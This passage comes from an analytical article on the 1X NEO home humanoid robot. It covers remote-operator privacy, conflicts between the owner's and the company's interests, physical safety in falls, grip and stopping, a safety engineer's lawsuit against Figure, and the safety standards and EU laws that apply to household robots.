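1. The owner books a time for a chore that NEO can't do alone, such as getting the house ready for dinner guests.
2. When the time comes, the owner lets the operator in with a spoken command or through the phone app.
3. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour, and stay that colour while the operator is connected.
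4. The operator sees the room through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about the eye level of an adult, and guides the robot through the chore.
5. The robot's software learns from the session, so that it should need less help next time.

The operators are 1X employees "physically present in the USA", according to the company's website, as quoted by Gizmodo. They can see and hear what goes on.

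Accounts of the other two safeguards differ. The Robot Report describes no-go zones as places the robot will never enter, whereas Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as places it can't enter under remote control. If the ban is total, as Smartmania also describes it, an owner who keeps operators out of the bathroom must clean it without the robot's help. Blurring might cover everyone in view or only those who ask not to appear. Either way, it leaves objects such as letters and pill bottles visible.

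All these controls belong to the owner, who may not be the person living with the robot. A daughter could buy NEO for her mother, book the sessions from her own phone and approve each one without her mother knowing. She could also look through the cameras herself, since 1X's order page, *NEO*, offers owners a way to pilot the robot from anywhere in the world with a headset. Her mother might mind that more than a visit from a stranger, particularly if they disagree about whether the mother is coping. The coloured rings are little help to someone who sees poorly or can't remember what the colours mean. A spoken announcement and a way for the person in the room to end the session would protect the mother better.

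### The owner's interest and the maker's

In the assistance game, the robot and the person share one reward. With NEO, the company 1X is a third party with its own reward. Both the owner and 1X want the laundry folded, since satisfied customers are good for 1X's business. But the owner would usually prefer that nobody watch, while 1X gains from recordings of laundry in homes it has never seen.

A small calculation shows how these interests can come apart. Say that folded laundry is worth 10 points to the owner and an hour with an operator in the room costs him 4 points of privacy. NEO alone has a 60% chance of finishing, and with an operator the chance is 95%:

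alone = 0.6 × 10 = 6

with an operator = 0.95 × 10 − 4 = 5.5

He is slightly better off leaving the robot to try. If the software that suggests sessions also counted the recording as worth 2 points to 1X, the operator's score would rise to 7.5 and the software would recommend a session. Paying the operator, however, gives 1X a reason to suggest fewer sessions. There is no evidence that NEO pushes owners towards sessions. But an owner can't tell from a suggestion whose interests it was based on, and the AI models used to plan robots' actions often give privacy a low priority even without a commercial reason.

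Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 accepts a "social contract", because the company can't improve the product without customers' data. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that he compares 1X to a big sister who helps, unlike a Big Brother who only watches, and says that owners can decide how much data to share in exchange for a more useful robot. Owners can also refuse to let 1X use their data for training. In published answers to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), the company says it doesn't sell the data or use it to build profiles of people.

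Some competitors have been less open about their use of remote operators. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks to guests in October 2024, people were partly controlling them remotely, which Elon Musk did not mention on stage.

Opting out stops 1X from training on the data, but a remote operator still has to see the bedroom to fold laundry there. Even when NEO works alone, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers, though the company says it does not keep the data. Opting out later also has limited effect. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who used to head the internet bureau of the New York attorney general's office, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, undoing it is "virtually impossible".

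The documents available at pre-order don't make clear which of these promises would bind the company. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visits, orders and job applications, but doesn't mention footage from the robot. The pre-order terms refer customers to that policy and defer the terms of sale until the company invites them to buy.

Defenders of remote operation point out that people already let cleaners and plumbers into their homes. The comparison is reasonable up to a point. A cleaner also sees the unwashed dishes and the letters, and because she is physically there, she could steal something or hurt someone. Some people who need a lot of help might well prefer an operator, because the house feels emptier when nobody has come in.

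But a cleaner takes home only a memory of the bedroom, while a recording can be copied, hacked or handed to the police. McGee lists subpoenas, search warrants and intruders among the risks. The client normally meets the cleaner, can ask for the same one next week, and can see when she opens a drawer. She may learn a better way to fold towels and use it in the next house, but she doesn't pass on pictures of the first. NEO's owner could get something closer to this if 1X offered a regular operator and deleted the video after each session, though the company would then lose much of what it wants from the deal.

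Steve Crowe, an editor at The Robot Report, thinks 1X should make remote operation the main service. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* (2025), he argues that no humanoid can yet do all the laundry on its own, from emptying pockets to putting folded clothes in the drawer, and that remote workers could clean homes and help in elder care long before one can. He also cites Kyle Vogt, who runs a rival home-robot company and thinks people accepted the privacy risks of Airbnb and Uber once the services were convenient enough. A reader who described himself as old replied that he didn't have time to wait for something better.

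That reply is a good argument for selling the service but a weak one for collecting users' data in exchange. Someone who can't fold laundry has much less room to refuse that exchange than someone who can but dislikes it, so the offer is not equally voluntary for both. When TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data gathered in their homes, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a robot housekeeper, 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy, 73 said it was what they had always dreamed of, and 48 were happy to take part. The respondents were volunteers on a technology site's channel, and the poll didn't distinguish those who need help from those who would simply like it.

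### Pictures from test vacuum cleaners

Household footage has leaked from a robot company's supply chain before. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner took pictures inside testers' homes to train its software. Some of the contract workers in Venezuela who labelled objects in the pictures shared images in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review revealed the leak in December 2022.

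The testers had agreed to the data collection, but several later said they had not understood that strangers would look at the pictures. Both iRobot and the company that managed the labelling said that sharing the pictures broke their contracts. The pictures got out despite those contracts because each extra organisation that handles footage adds people who can copy it.

This case differs from NEO's in that the vacuum cleaners were test machines, not products on sale, and 1X says NEO's operators are its own employees. But that statement doesn't cover who labels the robot's recordings, which is a separate job. A humanoid can also record more of a home than a vacuum cleaner, which films from ankle height and can't open doors. Buyers of a humanoid would do well to ask who labels the video, in which country, and how long each copy is kept.

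### Falling, gripping and stopping

NEO weighs 30 kilograms, which is light for its size but enough to injure someone. If a rigid pole of the same height toppled from upright, its top would hit the floor at about √(3 × 9.8 × 1.68), or 7 metres a second. A robot that bends its knees as it falls would land more slowly, and padding spreads the force of the impact. NEO nearly fell while closing the dishwasher during the Wall Street Journal's test. If it had fallen, someone holding its arm for balance could have fallen too.

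1X has taken several precautions. Soft lattice material covers the hardware, and the joints have no gaps that could trap a finger. The motors pull on tendons, which limits how much force the robot can exert by accident. The company also gives a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car-crash testing where 1,000 is a traditional limit. For a steady deceleration, the score is:

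score = duration in seconds × (deceleration in g)^2.5

A head that slows at 57 g for a hundredth of a second scores about 245. The specifications don't describe the collision the figure is based on, which could be a swinging arm, a bump at walking pace or a fall. The criterion also covers only the head, but a frail person who is knocked over may well break a hip.

Grip is a separate problem because a hand strong enough to be useful can also hurt someone. To hold a glass that weighs 3 newtons, the robot has to press with 3 newtons from each side if the friction coefficient between fingers and glass is 0.5. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, it has to press with 7.5 newtons. NEO's arm can carry 18 pounds (about 80 newtons), and holding that load by friction alone at a coefficient of 0.5 takes about 80 newtons from each side. A robot that can grip that hard can't rely on weak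 motors to protect the glass, so it has to choose the right force. Touch sensors help by detecting when an object starts to slip, but they are less useful for recognizing that the robot is holding the wrist of someone who wants to pull away.

Cutting the power to a legged robot can cause an accident, although this is the usual way to make a dangerous machine safe. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second. NEO's joints are also designed to yield easily when pushed, so without power they would probably fold under the robot's weight.

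Engineers therefore distinguish between cutting power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. A humanoid could sit or kneel first. That takes a few seconds and requires the motors and software to work, but their failure may be why someone pressed the stop button. The right response also depends on where the person is. A robot crushing someone's hand should release its grip immediately, while one standing over someone's chair should keep its legs working until it has moved away. One possible design lets the arms go slack while the legs stay powered.

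The off-switch game gave switching off a value of 0, but the value may be well below 0 for a humanoid at the top of the stairs, which could fall. Losing the operator can have the same effect as losing power. In December 2025, a Tesla robot collapsed on camera, apparently because its operator had disconnected. A humanoid for the home needs to be able to keep its balance and put down what it is carrying when the Wi-Fi fails.

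### A safety engineer sues Figure

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California. He claimed that Figure had dismissed him in September for raising safety concerns. According to his complaint, he had warned executives that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that Figure had weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors.

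Figure said that it had dismissed him for poor performance, called his allegations falsehoods, and said it would discredit them in court.

The complaint gives only one side of a dispute, and it concerns another company's robots, not NEO. Even if every claim in it were true, it would not show how often such robots hurt people. But it does point to a problem for buyers, who can't easily find out how hard a robot hits in tests or which failures its maker has seen. The maker knows both and has commercial reasons to keep quiet about them. If customers have to rely on employees to object, the customers' safety depends partly on how the company treats those employees.

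### Wheels instead of legs

A robot on a wide, heavy base doesn't fall when the power goes off. Stretch, the robot that reminds a man in New Hampshire to eat lunch, is built this way, with a slim mast and an arm that slides outwards. The SeeLight S1, from the Chinese company GigaAI, also moves around the home on wheels. But these robots can't climb stairs or cross high thresholds, which matters little in a flat that already suits a wheelchair but a lot in a two-storey house.

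A wheeled robot can still tip over. For example, a 25-kilogram robot whose centre of mass sits 17 centimetres inside the edge of its base could safely hold 2 kilograms half a metre beyond that edge, because 2 × 50 = 100 is well below 25 × 17 = 425. Holding 9 kilograms there would bring the first figure to 450, and the robot would tip. Software can block such a lift, but a two-legged robot has to manage its balance even when standing still.

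Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, makes a similar case for a factory humanoid called AIR. It runs on wheels, its motors sit in the torso, and its light arms give way on contact, so its safety comes from how it is built rather than from software restraints. The company says it designed AIR under ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people in industry. Like NEO, AIR starts each new job under a human operator, and its software learns from the recordings. The factory recordings show cables and circuit boards rather than people's private lives at home.

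### What the safety rules cover

In the United States, where 1X plans to deliver first, no regulator has to approve an ordinary household robot before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if a product proves dangerous, and companies must report serious hazards. European law requires more before a product goes on sale. The table lists the main international standards and European laws, and how much each covers beyond physical injury.

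| Rule | Status | Reach beyond physical injury |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, personal care robots | Published in 2014; ISO has drafted a wider revision | Mental stress, as a hazard |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that must balance | Working draft in 2025 | Little; written for industry |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Stress, and telling people what the robot will do |
| EU AI Act | Bans apply since February 2025; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Fundamental rights and some kinds of manipulation |
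| EU medical device law | In force | Medical benefit to the patient |

ISO 13482 is the closest fit to a home robot. It covers robots that fetch and carry, physically assist a person's movement, or transport people. The maker has to identify hazards, design them out where possible, add protective measures for the rest, and warn users about whatever remains. The hazards include instability, contact with moving parts, and wrong decisions by the robot. Wrong decisions count only if they could hurt someone, so bringing tea to a woman who wanted water is outside the standard unless the tea could harm her. The draft revision widens the subject from personal care robots to service robots in general, but it still doesn't test how well they serve people.

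ISO 25785-1 covers robots with "actively controlled stability", whether on legs or on wheels. Its engineers have to decide what counts as a safe stop for these robots, since cutting power can make them fall. But the standard applies only to industrial workplaces, where employers can train staff and mark off areas of floor. A home has toddlers, rugs and people asleep on the sofa, so a humanoid that meets the industrial standard would still need a separate assessment for home use.

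The EU Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Makers must assess risks, meet a long list of health and safety requirements, and put a CE mark on the product. Several requirements apply directly to a remotely operated humanoid. A power cut, a lost network connection or a connection to a remote device must not create a dangerous situation. A maker can leave out an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, which gives designers of balancing robots some flexibility. If self-learning software performs a safety function, such as keeping the robot from striking people, an independent body must check it. 1X plans to sell outside the United States from 2027, and any NEO that first goes on the European market after 20 January that year will have to comply.

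This law also partly addresses how people experience a robot. Designers must consider the psychological stress of working close to a machine, and machines that act with some autonomy should, where relevant, communicate what they are about to do and why. That would help someone who is startled when an arm moves without warning, but it would not help her change what the arm does. The independent check covers only safety functions, so it does not apply to software that decides how to fold her clothes or which room to tidy first.

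**The AI Act** has broader aims, protecting fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, check their training data and let people oversee and stop the system. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks. The negotiations also reopened the question of whether the Act should apply to machinery directly or only through the Machinery Regulation, so makers of household robots have to read the two laws together.

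Companies are already banned from using AI to exploit a person's age or disability in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a companion robot that frightens a lonely man into paying for a subscription, but probably not one that keeps him chatting so long that he misses bingo night, because the harm would be hard to prove. Another provision requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but it was not written for the more sensitive moment with NEO, when a human takes over from the AI. Data-protection law is a better guide because it gives rights to everyone in the footage, including guests and home care workers. According to TechRadar, only 20 US states had general privacy laws in April 2025.

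Whether a robot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. European law includes products intended to treat or monitor disease or to compensate for a disability. American law also depends on intended use. 1X sells NEO as a housekeeper, so it does not become a medical device when someone with paralysis buys it. If NEO's arm were sold specifically to feed people who can't use their hands, the arm might well be one. PARO, the robot seal, counts as a medical device in the United States, though it looks like a toy. A company can sometimes avoid the stricter rules by claiming less for its product, even if it expects some of its customers to be disabled.

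In Europe, the maker of a robot that qualifies as a medical device needs clinical evidence that it works as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. ISO 13482 excludes medical devices, so separate standards apply. Of these regimes, only medical device regulation requires evidence that the machine benefits the patient, but assessors judge it against an intended purpose that the maker defines.

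Lawmakers have a sensible reason to leave preferences alone. A limit on how hard a robot may strike a skull can be much the same for everyone, while one person wants the robot to chat and another wants silence. A buyer who dislikes how a robot works can return it, but that protection is weak when a care home or a relative chose the machine. A regulator could still require makers to provide controls, such as a way for the person in the room to refuse a remote session or change how the robot approaches, without deciding how anyone should use them. Under the present rules, an assessor would have reason to ask about Jonathan Ko's wish for a fork that stayed below his eyeline only if a higher approach were unsafe or kept the food from reaching his mouth.
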